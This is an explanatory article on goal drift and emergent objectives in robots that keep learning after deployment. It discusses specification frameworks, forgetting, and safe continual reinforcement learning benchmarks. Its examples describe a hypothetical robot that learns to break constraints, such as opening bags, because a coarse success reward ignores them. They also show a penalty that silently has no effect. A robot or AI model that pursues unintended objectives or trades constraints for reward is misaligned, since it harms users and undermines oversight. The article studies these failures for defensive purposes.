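# Goal drift and emergent objectives in robots that keep learning

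## What goal drift means in a robot that keeps learning

Goal drift in a robot is a lasting change in the outcomes it pursues or the constraints it respects, away from what its designers and users specified. The change comes from the robot's own learning or accumulated experience. Only robots that keep learning after deployment can drift in this sense. An industrial arm that repeats a stored program may wear out or meet a part that does not fit, but its work does not change the program. During 2026, several research groups ran robots whose behaviour changes with the work they do, and makers of household humanoids advertise machines that gain abilities after delivery.

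### Policy, reward and specification

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into actions. In recent robots it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which reports experiments with 96 physical robots on tasks such as packing phones, writes the policy as π_θ(A | o, g). Here o is what the robot observes (camera images and readings of its own posture), g is the instruction in words, A is a short sequence of movements, and θ is the weights. The policy gives the probability of each A for a given o and g. A network that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements is called a vision-language-action model, and training it means changing θ.

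Training needs some measure of better and worse. One such measure is a reward, a number that training is meant to increase, and it can be very coarse. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 16 physical two-armed robots from the company AgiBot on eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea. The reward was 1 when an attempt ended in success and 0 otherwise. *Learning from Fleet Experience* has the same kind of target, although its training method copies actions from successful attempts and computes no reward along the way. Its target, J(θ) = E[y(τ)], is the probability of success, where τ is one attempt at the task, y is 1 if a human operator labels the attempt a success and 0 if not, and E is the average over attempts.

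A specification describes what designers and users want the robot to do and avoid, in terms that somebody can check its behaviour against. It usually covers more than the reward does. For example, an imaginary household robot must clear the kitchen after meals by putting dishes in the dishwasher, food in the fridge and rubbish in the bin. It may keep learning, but it must not open bags or enter the study. At delivery, its violation rate, the share of tasks in which it breaks one of these constraints, is 1%.

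Suppose this robot earns a reward of 1 for a clear worktop. It earns the same reward whether it moves a shopping bag aside or opens the bag and puts the contents in the fridge, even though the two attempts differ under the specification. The rewards differ only if the person who labels the attempts notices the bag and marks a failure.

### Continual and open-ended learning

Continual learning is learning from a stream of experience, including after deployment. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, describes it as acquiring new skills incrementally, or adapting to new surroundings, without retraining from scratch. Somebody still assigns the robot its task. The kitchen robot learns continually if it gets better at stacking dishes from the ones it stacks each week.

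Open-ended learning is continual learning in which the robot also chooses what to learn. With time to spare after clearing the kitchen, an open-ended learner might start practising on drawer handles without being asked. It does this because of intrinsic motivation, a built-in drive to seek novelty, surprise or growing competence regardless of the task. Any continual learner can drift, but an open-ended one has an additional way to drift because its choices affect what experience it learns from next.

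### Drift and four things that resemble it

Suppose that after three more months of training, the kitchen robot has begun to open shopping bags on the worktop week after week, though it can still clear the worktop without touching them. Training counted attempts that ended with an empty worktop as successes, and made whatever happened in those attempts more likely. The goal drift is the rise above the 1% rate at delivery, which was a fault the robot arrived with.

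The robot in this example has not necessarily acquired a new aim. It still works towards a clear worktop but no longer respects a limit on how it gets there. If it also began to fetch bags from the hall and open them, opening bags would have become an emergent objective, meaning an outcome that the robot comes to pursue across situations although nobody specified it. Here, a robot "pursues" an outcome if its behaviour tends to bring that outcome about from different starting points and despite obstacles, whether or not the robot wants anything.

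Some changes clearly fall outside the definition. A greasy camera lens that spoils one afternoon's work has only a temporary effect, and a loose gripper is a mechanical fault rather than a result of learning. A robot that learns to keep out of the study more reliably than it did at delivery has changed which constraints it respects, but the change brings it closer to its specification. Four other cases are harder to classify.

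Loss of skill also leaves the kitchen in a worse state. After training on a new model of dishwasher, the robot drops wine glasses that it used to stack safely, though it still reaches for them and carries them towards the rack. This loss of earlier behaviour when a network trains on something new is usually called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning for Embodied Agents* (Dascalu, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that reviews the field, attributes it to a trade-off in which a network must change readily to adapt well to new tasks but resist change to keep old ones.

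Whether forgetting counts as drift depends on what the robot has forgotten. A robot may have learned to keep out of the study, and further training can erase that behaviour, so that forgetting causes drift. A robot that can no longer recognise a bag, and tips one out as it would a bowl, has only lost a skill. Its violation rate still rises, so the rate alone is not enough to distinguish drift from a lost skill.

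A robot's behavior can also change because the household changed, even if its policy did not. Suppose the family removes the study door, and the robot mistakes the study floor for more of the kitchen and enters. An engineer can check for this by loading the delivery checkpoint, a saved copy of the robot's complete learned state at delivery, and running it in the kitchen as it is now. If the old copy enters the study as often as the current one, later learning is not the cause.

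The same comparison gives the same result when the goal was wrong from the start of deployment. Suppose everything left on the worktops of the maker's test kitchens was dirty or rubbish, and the robot learned to empty worktops, which in those kitchens amounted to clearing up. In its first week in a home, it puts the morning's post in the bin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an objective that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. If the family kept its post outside the kitchen at first, the fault could stay hidden for months, until they started leaving post on the worktop. Running the delivery checkpoint can therefore rule out learning since delivery as the cause, but it doesn't distinguish a new environment from an old mistake.

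Sometimes people's wishes change but the written specification does not. If the family turns the study into a dining room, the robot still complies with the specification by keeping out, but it fails to clear the dinner plates. The remedy is to update the specification and record the date, so that anyone who later compares the robot's behaviour with it knows which version was in force.

These causes can contribute to one another. When a family starts ordering its groceries online, more bags end up on the worktop, which is a change of environment. The robot then makes more attempts in which opening a bag leads to a clear worktop, and if training reinforces those attempts, the result is goal drift. An investigator who finds only the change in shopping habits will miss the part that training played.

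### Three routes by which behaviour can change

Training the weights θ further on new experience changes the policy itself, so the robot responds differently to a scene it has met many times. Because the same weights serve many tasks, training on one task can also change how the robot performs others.

Stored experience can change behaviour while the weights stay fixed. A robot with an experience memory records past episodes or lessons and consults them before acting. If the kitchen robot has stored the lesson that a task went quickly after it emptied a bag, it may retrieve that lesson the next time a bag is in the way. Someone who compares only the robot's current weights with those at delivery will find no difference.

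Only open-ended learners can drift through their interests, which are learned preferences for spending time on certain objects or activities. One common design steers the robot towards activities where it is making the most learning progress, measured by how fast its prediction errors fall or its competence rises. If the kitchen robot is progressing fastest with zips, it will spend its spare time on zips, many of which are on bags. What it practises may then change its weights or be stored in its memory, so the routes can combine. Each route still requires different evidence: saved checkpoints for the weights, the contents of the store for the memory, and a log of how the robot spends unassigned time for the interests.

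### Where the concern came from

Developmental robotics is modeled on how infants develop, and since the early 2000s it has produced robots that choose what to practice. Such a robot may become very good at things its owner has no use for. The purpose framework, one recent response to this problem, ties the goals a robot sets for itself to what people want from it.

Researchers in AI safety started from assigned tasks. They asked whether a system that learns to do what its training rewards might end up pursuing something its makers never intended. They worked mostly with simulated agents and language models, but the worry now appears in the robotics literature as well. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists "alignment drift" in a table of threats to agents that have memory, use tools and modify themselves, without estimating how often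 it occurs.

### Where the learning takes place in late 2026

According to Market Business News, the International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, but that total does not show how many of them learn. Four research systems from 2026, all using physical robots, provide better evidence on learning after deployment. Wang and colleagues studied one, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes another. The third is *SOP* (2026), an earlier AgiBot system for tasks such as folding cloth and assembling boxes. The fourth is *Training in Deployment* (2026), in which a person wearing a virtual-reality controller can take over from the robot mid-task. People chose the tasks in all four, so the learning was continual but not open-ended.

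| System | Physical robots | Where the weights change | How the new weights come into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SOP* | A fleet on several tasks | A central learner in the cloud | Robots fetch them, typically within seconds to tens of seconds, and switch between attempts |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | A central learner | The learner sends them out every 50 training steps |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Up to 96 | Cloud servers | The cloud also computes the movements, so the policy never runs on the robot |
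| *Training in Deployment* | Real-robot client | A learner separate from the robot's controller | A server loads them and switches between attempts |

None of these robots changed its own weights. In the study with 96 robots, six cloud servers ran the learning loop, and a single attempt at packing a phone produced 1.58 gigabytes of data to learn from. Such systems are appealing because they can make robots better at their tasks. In this study, success at phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on robots that had supplied none of the training data.

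One reason to keep the work off the robot is the size of the models. *On-Device Robotic Planning* (2026) cites OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, which needs about 15 gigabytes of graphics memory and produces six actions a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. These requirements are far beyond the small computers many robots carry, and training the model takes more computing resources than running it.

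Some research explores learning on board the robot. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) describes CogRun, a design that runs the whole learning process on the robot's own hardware, for places where wireless links fail. It presents this as a departure from current practice, which typically relies on the cloud. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes a robot model that learns in the field through the stored-experience route described above, writing "competence capsules" into a memory without the gradient calculations that training a model's weights ordinarily requires.

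Companies that build humanoids for the home describe a similar division of labour in less detail. Figure, a Californian maker, says its third-generation robot has a fast wireless link through which the fleet can upload terabytes of data "for continuous learning and improvement". It also says it can send new behaviours to every robot at once by over-the-air update. *Helix*, Figure's announcement of its vision-language-action model, describes a network that runs entirely on processors inside the robot, but this does not mean the network is trained there.

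When Figure tested a later version in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, it used the same fixed checkpoint for each task in every home, so the robots did not adapt to those homes (Infobae, *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama*, 2026). Figure reported that the robots completed 56% of trials, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that this result has had no independent peer review.

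1X takes orders for a home robot named NEO. In the company's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) write that NEO will learn new skills with continued use. The means they mention are software updates, sessions in which a human expert guides the robot through an unfamiliar chore, and a memory that carries over between conversations. They describe no process by which a single NEO retrains itself, though 1X does say that NEO runs models on board. In its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that data from real tasks helps build NEO's base intelligence and that owners can opt out.

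Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, wants to build software that writes its own code and simulations to improve the company's humanoid robots. TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* describes the system as under development, with people still assessing performance.

On this evidence, most learning that changes a robot's weights happens on computers elsewhere, and a household robot adds mainly memory on its own. Central training lets the maker test a checkpoint before release, though a system that delivers new weights within seconds leaves little time for testing. Central training also means that the kitchen robot can start opening bags because of what happened in other people's kitchens, so training on pooled experience has to count as the robot's own learning, even when it happens elsewhere. Both AgiBot systems also mix older human demonstrations into the training data, so even the maker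 may find it hard to tell which part of the mixture changed a behaviour. Two robots on the same version can still come to behave differently because they have stored different memories.

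## Writing a specification that later behaviour can be checked against

To judge whether a robot has drifted, people need a record, made before it started work, of what they wanted from it. "Keep the kitchen tidy" is too vague, because two people who watch the same evening's work can disagree about whether the robot complied. In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) offer a more exact way to record what people want. They developed it for open-ended learners, which they consider the hardest case because these robots generate their own goals. The latest version of the paper is titled *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*. The work is theoretical, and its scenarios are hypothetical rather than run on a physical or simulated robot.

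### Purposes, needs and missions

The paper's April 2025 revision defines a purpose as what designers or users want the robot to learn, do or not do, regardless of where it works. A designer's purpose might be that the robot must not harm people. A shopkeeper's might be that it discards rotten fruit from the bench, or merely that it learns to handle fruit so that it can take on more specific jobs later. Instructions for an ordinary machine rarely include a general learning purpose like this last one, but an open-ended learner needs one because it chooses for itself what to practise.

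The framework has three levels. At the human level, a purpose such as sorting fruit into containers leads to a different goal in each place. For example, the goal in one shop is to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate, while in another it is to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The robot level is divided the same way, into purposes that hold everywhere and goals that belong to one place. The third level is the place itself, called the domain, which includes the robot's body as well as its surroundings. It is the only level with states that an outside observer can check.

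A robot's purposes are either needs, which designers build in before delivery, or missions, which the robot acquires while it operates. A robot can therefore start work without a mission, in which case all its behaviour comes from its needs. A need for energy sends it to the charger when the battery runs low. A need for knowledge makes it handle objects and collect images of them. A need for contact with its users makes it approach people, who can then give it its first mission through an instruction or a demonstration.

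The framework allows the robot to generate its own missions, in addition to those people give it, to serve a need or mission it already has. The kitchen robot, whose mission is to clear worktops, might adopt a second mission of keeping bags out of the kitchen. That could be helpful, or it could grow into an emergent objective, so a specification for an open-ended learner should state which self-generated missions the robot may act on without asking.

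### From a purpose to states of the world

Baldassarre and colleagues express a purpose as a set of points. The points belong to an encoding space, a simplified description of the world that keeps only the features relevant to the purpose, such as the number of dirty plates on the worktop. A utility function u gives each point e a number, positive for outcomes people want and negative for outcomes they want to avoid. In slightly simplified notation:

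- purpose: P = {e : u(e) ≠ 0}
- goal: G = {o : enc(o) ∈ P}
- state-goal: S = {s : obs(s) ∈ G}

Here s is a state of the domain, obs(s) is what an observer perceives in that state, and enc maps an observation to a point in the encoding space. A state belongs to the state-goal if its encoded observation has some utility. The person and the robot each have their own version of all three sets. A mission adds a function that maps the robot's points to the person's, and each point of the mission takes the utility of the human point it maps to. For a need, the designer writes the utility function by hand.

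Triangular alignment holds when the person's purpose and the robot's purpose lead to the same state-goal. The person and the robot may perceive and describe the kitchen quite differently, since only their state-goals have to agree. The condition is attractive for a specification because an inspector can compare states of the kitchen without interpreting the robot's network.

The definitions need additions before anyone can use them as a checklist. Since P contains every point with nonzero utility, two state-goals can coincide even when the robot seeks what the person wants to avoid. A correct mapping preserves the sign of the utility for a mission, but nothing ensures that the sign is right for a hand-written need. It is safer to list wanted and forbidden states separately and compare each list with its counterpart.

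For simplicity, the paper also considers only end states, not ongoing processes. A robot that crosses the study on its way to the bin leaves the kitchen looking the same as one that goes round. The prohibition can be checked only if the state includes some history, such as whether the robot has been in the study since the task began. If a bag of groceries and a bag of rubbish look identical to the robot's camera, a goal defined on the camera image cannot include one and exclude the other. The specification must then either require a better sensor or prohibit the robot from touching any closed bag.

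A specification should also state how much of a goal the robot has to master. Sometimes, as with clearing the kitchen, the user only needs the robot to reach at least one suitable state with competence above some threshold, where competence can mean the probability of producing that state within a trial. For a goal like "Learn to handle our crockery", the user wants the robot to master every suitable state, or as many as possible, because the particular job will be chosen later. The paper scores this second kind by averaging competence over the whole goal. Suppose the robot manages plates with a probability of 0.9, pans with 0.7 and glasses with 0.5, an average of 0.7. If later training cuts glasses to 0.2, the average drops to 0.6, but the robot still passes a test that requires only one item above 0.8.

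### How far two goals overlap

Triangular alignment is a yes-or-no condition, and a robot in a real home will rarely meet it exactly. Counting the states that two goals share shows how close the robot comes. The purpose framework does not include such a count, and the numbers in this example are invented. The kitchen robot has put all the dishes away, and a closed shopping bag remains on the worktop. The family accepts four outcomes, all with the bag still closed: on the table, on a chair, on the floor or left on the worktop. After months of training, the robot pursues five outcomes. Three are acceptable to the family, with the closed bag on the table, a chair or the floor. In the other two, the robot empties the bag into the fridge or the bin.

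| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of the family's acceptable outcomes that the robot pursues | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Precision: share of the robot's outcomes that the family accepts | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Overlap: shared outcomes as a share of all outcomes on either list | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

Low coverage matters little to this family, because one acceptable result is enough. Low precision is more serious, since any outcome outside the family's list may break a constraint. Suppose that at delivery the robot pursued only the three shared outcomes and opened bags only by accident. In that case, precision has since fallen from 1 to 0.6 and overlap from 0.75 to 0.5, while coverage has stayed at 0.75. A test of whether the robot can still clear the worktop properly would have shown no change.

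These figures depend on how the states are divided up. If the list has a separate outcome for each of three fridge shelves, precision drops to 3 in 7 although the robot behaves as before, so the maker should settle the list before deployment. The figures also don't reflect how often a violation happens. A robot that empties a bag once a week scores the same as one that does it every night, so the figures should be reported with the violation rate and a statistical test of whether any change is larger than chance would explain.

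### When purposes conflict

A robot with several purposes needs a rule for choosing between them. Under a hard hierarchy, it must satisfy high-priority purposes, such as safety, before pursuing the rest. Under weighted arbitration, each purpose i has a priority π_i, and the robot seeks states with a high total utility, U = Σ π_i · u_i(e_i).

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the weighted rule with a robot that shares its surroundings with a person and a battery charger. Its need for energy has priority 2, and its mission of being near a smiling person during the day has priority 10. In the first two daytime trials, the robot reaches the person and neglects its battery. At night the mission has no value and the robot recharges, though in one trial it passes the sleeping person on the way. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives visits at night a negative utility. In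 the next four trials, the robot visits the person by day, recharges when necessary, and leaves them alone at night.

Whether a real robot would behave like this depends on how someone scales the utilities. In the paper's example of a linear scale, touching the charger with the battery at 0.3 has a utility of 0.7, so recharging contributes at most 2 × 1 = 2, when the battery is flat. If a visit can also be worth up to 1, it contributes up to 5 × 1 = 5. Even with a flat battery, a robot that compared the two directly would go to the person instead of recharging unless the visit was worth less than 0.4.

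The paper also describes a probabilistic rule, in which the chance of choosing a purpose is proportional to e^(βπu). A larger β makes the robot more likely to choose the purpose with the higher πu. With β at 1 and both utilities at their maximum, the robot would choose the charger about 5% of the time. A user who lowers a priority from 10 to 5 could hardly foresee either result.

Weights also allow a robot to trade a constraint against a task. Suppose a clear worktop has utility 1 and priority 3, an opened bag has utility −1 and priority 2, and the robot can clear the worktop only by opening the bag. Opening it then has a net value of 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot opens it. Raising the priority of the prohibition to 4 changes the net value to −1, and the robot leaves the bag closed. If the family later raises the priority of tidying to 5, the net value returns to 1 and the robot opens the bag,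 even though the priority of the prohibition is still 4.

A hard hierarchy rules out that trade, but the robot will give up any amount of useful work for a slight improvement in a higher-ranked purpose. If the top purpose is to minimise the risk of breakage, the robot can always reduce the risk further by leaving the glasses where they are, so the kitchen stays dirty. Each high-ranked purpose therefore needs a threshold at which it counts as satisfied. Constrained reinforcement learning does something similar during training by raising reward subject to a limit on violations. A separate safety layer can enforce the ranking at run time.

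For the kitchen robot, it seems sensible to rank the prohibitions and keep weights for choices among ordinary chores. Its specification might then begin like this:

| Purpose | Form in the robot | Evidence for a later check | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not open bags | Need | Video of every bag the gripper touches | 1 |
| Do not enter the study | Mission from the family | Position log for the whole task | 1 |
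| Keep the battery above 15% | Need | Battery log | 2 |
| Clear the kitchen after meals | Mission from the family | Final photographs of worktop, dishwasher, fridge and bin | 3 |

Baldassarre and colleagues recommend adjusting the priorities when circumstances change and leaving the utility functions alone, so that a change in how much a purpose matters does not distort which outcomes satisfy it. This also helps an inspector, because the two kinds of change appear in separate records. In some designs, the robot makes the adjustment itself. *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, by Romero, Bellas and Duro, addresses robots that balance their own drives, the internal quantities that make a purpose urgent. Such a robot could depart from its specification even if its utility functions never change, so the specification should give a permitted range for each priority.

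### From a spoken request to a formula

Families make requests in ordinary language rather than writing utility functions. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn these requests into something a robot can compute. Each mission has a drive function that is zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission and rises as the situation moves away from that state.

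One language model restates the user's request and asks questions until the user confirms the restatement. A built-in "alignment need" motivates the robot to seek this clarification. The user can also show a picture of the intended result, which a separate vision-language model describes in words. A second language model splits the agreed purpose into missions, each with a label and a weight. A third writes a drive function for each mission as a line of Python code that uses quantities the robot can sense. If the robot cannot do the job, the system tells the user.

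To test the dialogue, Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three jobs: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders by size. No robot moved in this part of the work. They compared each restatement with an ideal description written by hand, using cosine similarity, which scores how close two texts are in meaning, up to 1 for identical meaning. The raw requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Dialogue raised the scores significantly for all three jobs, to high and stable values. Adding a picture to the dialogue mainly saved time. The exchange took 3 rounds on average with a picture and 4.5 without one, and some exchanges without one took as many as 11.

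This is encouraging for jobs that consist of moving objects, but none of the three contained a prohibition. Text similarity would be a weak test of a prohibition, because "enter the study" and "do not enter the study" share almost all their words and may score as close in meaning.

An expert then judged the missions and drive functions by hand. The ideal descriptions always produced valid missions, and vague requests did much better with dialogue than without. For stacking, the drive functions failed in 6 of 15 cases even after dialogue, which Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute to ambiguity left in the restatement. They also observed that the drive functions are essentially the same on every run when the purpose is clear, but often differ when it is ambiguous. Anyone writing a specification could therefore run the translation several times and ask the user to clarify if the drive functions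 differ.

Someone should also read the formulas, as the published set for the apples shows. For the mission to place the red apple on the right, the drive is max(0, 0.5 − x_red), where x_red is the apple's position across the table. The drive is 0.2 when x_red is 0.3, and zero when x_red is 0.5 or more. For the mission to hold the green apple, the drive is |gripper − 1| + |x_robot − x_green| + |y_robot − y_green|, where gripper is 1 when the robot holds an object. The weights rise in the order of the steps: 0.2 for holding the red apple, 0.4 for placing it, 0.6 for holding the green apple and 0.8 for placing it.

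Holding an apple is only an intermediate step, and its drive rises again once the robot lets go. Suppose a robot minimised the weighted sum of all four drives, with both apples on their correct sides, 0.6 apart, and its hand at the green one. The sum is 0.12 while the robot grips the apple and 0.92 after it opens its hand, so by these formulas it would do best never to let go, even though each drive looks reasonable on its own. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues report no such behaviour, and a robot that moves from one mission to the next need not add the drives together.

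The complete system then ran on a robot that had to place a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently finished in 3 to 4 iterations, close to the practical minimum given where the objects were. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues used both a simulated and a physical robot but do not say which of these runs were physical.

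### What a correct translation guarantees after months of learning

None of these trials tested whether alignment lasts through months of further learning, and Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues leave mechanisms that adapt over prolonged interaction to future work. A correct translation still provides a durable specification, because the drive functions are short formulas stored outside any policy's weights. An inspector can read them months later, confirm that nobody has edited them, and apply them to logged object positions. A vision-language-action model trained end to end has no such explicit statement of its goals, so its maker has to keep the specification elsewhere.

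A robot's behaviour can change even if the formula stays the same. The function enc, which turns observations into the quantities in the formula, may include an object recogniser that keeps learning. If further training leads the recogniser to label letters as rubbish, the robot throws the post away while following the same mission, "rubbish in the bin". Its log then shows the drive falling to zero, which normally indicates success. An inspector therefore needs measurements from a separate camera, or from a copy of the recogniser saved at delivery.

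A translation can also be faithful to an incomplete request. If the family never mentioned bags, the drive leaves them out, just as a reward for a clear worktop does, and the omission may do no harm until the robot learns to open bags.

Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that an initially aligned system might drift as it learns. Their framework divides the alignment of an open-ended learner into four sub-problems, which can also help an investigator locate the cause of drift. A shift in priorities falls under arbitration between purposes. A mission that no longer matches what the family asked for is a failure of human-robot alignment. Letters in the bin are a failure of grounding, which turns a general purpose into goals for a particular home. Broken glasses may show only a loss of competence. To tell these apart, the maker has to keep the delivered version of each part: the list of missions,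 the priorities, the drive functions, the recogniser and the policy checkpoint. Repeating the dialogue every few months would show whether the family's wishes have changed too.

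## Testing what further training does to the robot's constraints

A mission stored as a formula stays as people wrote it, but training keeps changing the weights that produce the robot's behaviour. The kitchen robot may arrive having learned to leave bags closed, then lose that habit while learning something unrelated.

### How an update for a new task overwrites an old constraint

Most training changes a network by gradient descent. The learner computes a loss, a number that is higher the worse the network does on examples from the current task. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight increased, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If none of the examples contains a bag, getting worse at handling bags doesn't raise the loss, so training doesn't avoid steps that have this effect.

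An example with two weights and invented values shows this. Suppose the kitchen robot pulls with a strength of w₁ + w₂ and leaves bags closed as long as w₁ is below 1.5. At delivery, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0. The family then buys a dishwasher with a stiff rack that needs a pull of 3, so the loss for the new task is L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 3)². The gradient is the same for both weights and starts at −2. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves the weights to 1.2 and 0.2. The third takes w₁ to 1.49, and the fourth takes it past the threshold to 1.59, so the robot starts opening bags. Training settles at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The robot could have learned the stronger pull by changing w₂ alone, but nothing in the training examples favoured that solution.

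### Maximising reward under a cost limit

Safe reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that deals with constraints, gives the robot a second number beside the reward. This number, the cost, rises when the robot breaks a rule. Training then looks for the policy that solves a constrained decision problem:

- maximise E[Σ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)]
- subject to E[Σ γⁱ C(sᵢ, aᵢ)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward and C the cost of taking action aᵢ in state sᵢ. E is the average over many runs, d is the limit, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. If C is 1 for opening a bag, and this can happen only once per task and counts fully whenever it happens, then d = 0.01 allows the violation rate the kitchen robot had at delivery. Because the limit applies to an average, individual violations can still occur. A rule that the robot must never break needs an additional safeguard, such as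 a filter that blocks actions at run time.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to a robot that moves from task to task. On every earlier task, the robot's current policy must still get a reward within a tolerance ε of what it got when it had learned that task, and satisfy that task's constraints. A robot fails the first condition if it forgets how to stack glasses, and the second if it starts opening bags.

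### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. After task A, the learner saves the weights θ* and estimates an importance Fᵢ for each weight i. During task B it minimises:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, and λ sets the strength of the protection. To estimate Fᵢ, the learner samples actions from task A and averages the squared gradient of each action's log-probability. A high Fᵢ means that a small change in weight i would noticeably change the probabilities of those actions.

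In the two-weight example, let F₁ = 2, F₂ = 0.4 and λ = 1. The total loss is now lowest at w₁ = 1.25 and w₂ = 1.25. Bags stay closed, but the robot pulls with a strength of 2.5 instead of the 3 it needs. Raising λ to 10 lowers w₁ to 1.08 but also reduces the pull to 1.46, so the robot hardly learns to use the new rack.

The protection depends on how accurate the importances are. If the learner sampled episodes with few bags, it may underestimate the importance of w₁. With the two importances swapped and λ back at 1, the minimum lies at w₁ = 2.25 and w₂ = 0.25. That puts w₁ further above the limit of 1.5 than training with no protection did.

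### A cheetah, an ant and a coffee mug

The first measurements come from *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), which used two standard simulated robots, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. Both earn reward for covering distance, and each time step above a speed limit counts as one violation. From time to time a robot loses limbs or gets them back, so it has to learn to move again.

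The paper compares three algorithms. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the cost limit into every update. PPO+EWC combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and ignores cost. Safe EWC adds a cost penalty to PPO+EWC by replacing the reward r with r − βC, where C is the cost and β is 5. On the intact cheetah, PPO+EWC had an average cost of 25,044, against 787 for CPO and 680 for Safe EWC. When the cheetah was intact again, CPO had lost 47% of its earlier reward, PPO+EWC 26% and Safe EWC 20%. With the front leg missing, PPO+EWC's cost was only 707, close to CPO's 630, probably because the cheetah seldom reaches the speed limit without that leg.

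The 2026 study covers eight algorithms and adds a simulated arm. The cheetah and ant change condition every million steps: intact, back legs missing, intact, front legs missing, back legs missing, intact, front legs missing, intact (the cheetah has one leg at each end). The arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug on its side has a cost of 90.

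Besides the three earlier algorithms, Coursey and colleagues tested plain PPO and two more safe methods, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, which adjust the penalty on cost during training. They also tested experience replay, which mixes stored experience from earlier tasks into the new training, and Cost-Fisher EWC, which changes how EWC computes its importances. Each cell below gives final reward, forgetting and total cost, in that order, with success rate in place of reward for the arm.

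| Algorithm | Half-cheetah | Ant | Arm and mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 0.242 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 0.022 / 9,181 | 89% / 0.440 / 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 0.588 / 496 | 2,709 / 0.303 / 886 | 85% / 0.560 / 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 / 0.284 / 831 | 2,676 / 0.001 / 1,010 | 12% / 0.025 / 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 / 0.242 / 577 | 2,689 / 0.013 / 801 | 1% / −0.618 / 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 / 0.242 / 6,423 | 3,645 / 0.008 / 11,062 | 88% / 0.366 / 130,253 |
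| Experience replay | 505 / 0.173 / 667 | ran out of memory | ran out of memory |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 0.180 / 393 | 2,690 / 0.051 / 312 | 14% / 0.070 / 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 / 0.221 / 6,294 | 3,740 / 0.006 / 11,209 | 79% / 0.510 / 126,259 |

Forgetting is the drop in reward (or success, for the arm) when the robot returns to a task, as a share of the range that measure covered during learning. It measures lost performance and does not directly measure lost constraints. All the figures are averages over five runs. The arm's costs varied so much between runs and tasks that PPO's standard deviation, 245,724, is more than twice its mean, so small differences in that column mean little.

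### Why remembering can preserve a violation

Adding EWC to PPO did not change the costs much. They fell somewhat for the cheetah and rose for the ant, whose reward also rose. This is because EWC's importance values record how much each weight mattered to the robot's behavior, whether or not the rules allowed that behavior, so EWC protects a cheetah's speeding if that is how it earned its reward.

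Strictly speaking, this is not goal drift, because PPO+EWC never learned to obey the speed limit. The arm's changes of task give better evidence that training weakens a constraint. When the arm first switched from the tap to the button, CPO's cost jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed. That jump might only mean that the arm had not yet learned to reach the button without hitting the mug. But the cost jumped again when the arm returned to the button after two million steps of practice, and Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO had forgotten the constraint.

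Safe EWC showed no such jump. On the cheetah and the ant it also had the lowest cost of any algorithm, and its reward was about as high as that of the safe methods. But on the arm it succeeded in only 14% of attempts. The scale of the penalty may partly explain this. The 2025 paper set β = 5 by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost, in experiments where a bad step costs 1 and so takes 5 off the reward. For the arm, a step with the mug on its side costs 90 and takes off 450, a penalty so large that an arm can do well by hardly moving.

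Where the penalty enters the calculation also matters. In one variant, Coursey and colleagues added β times the cost to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The cheetah's cost was then 6,422.6 and its reward 2,036.6, exactly the same as for PPO+EWC with no penalty. They suggest that the other terms in the loss may have outweighed the penalty. An exact match more likely means that the penalty had no effect at all. A recorded cost is a constant, and adding a constant to a loss does not change its gradient. An engineer who finds a "safety term" in a robot's training code should check that it alters the updates.

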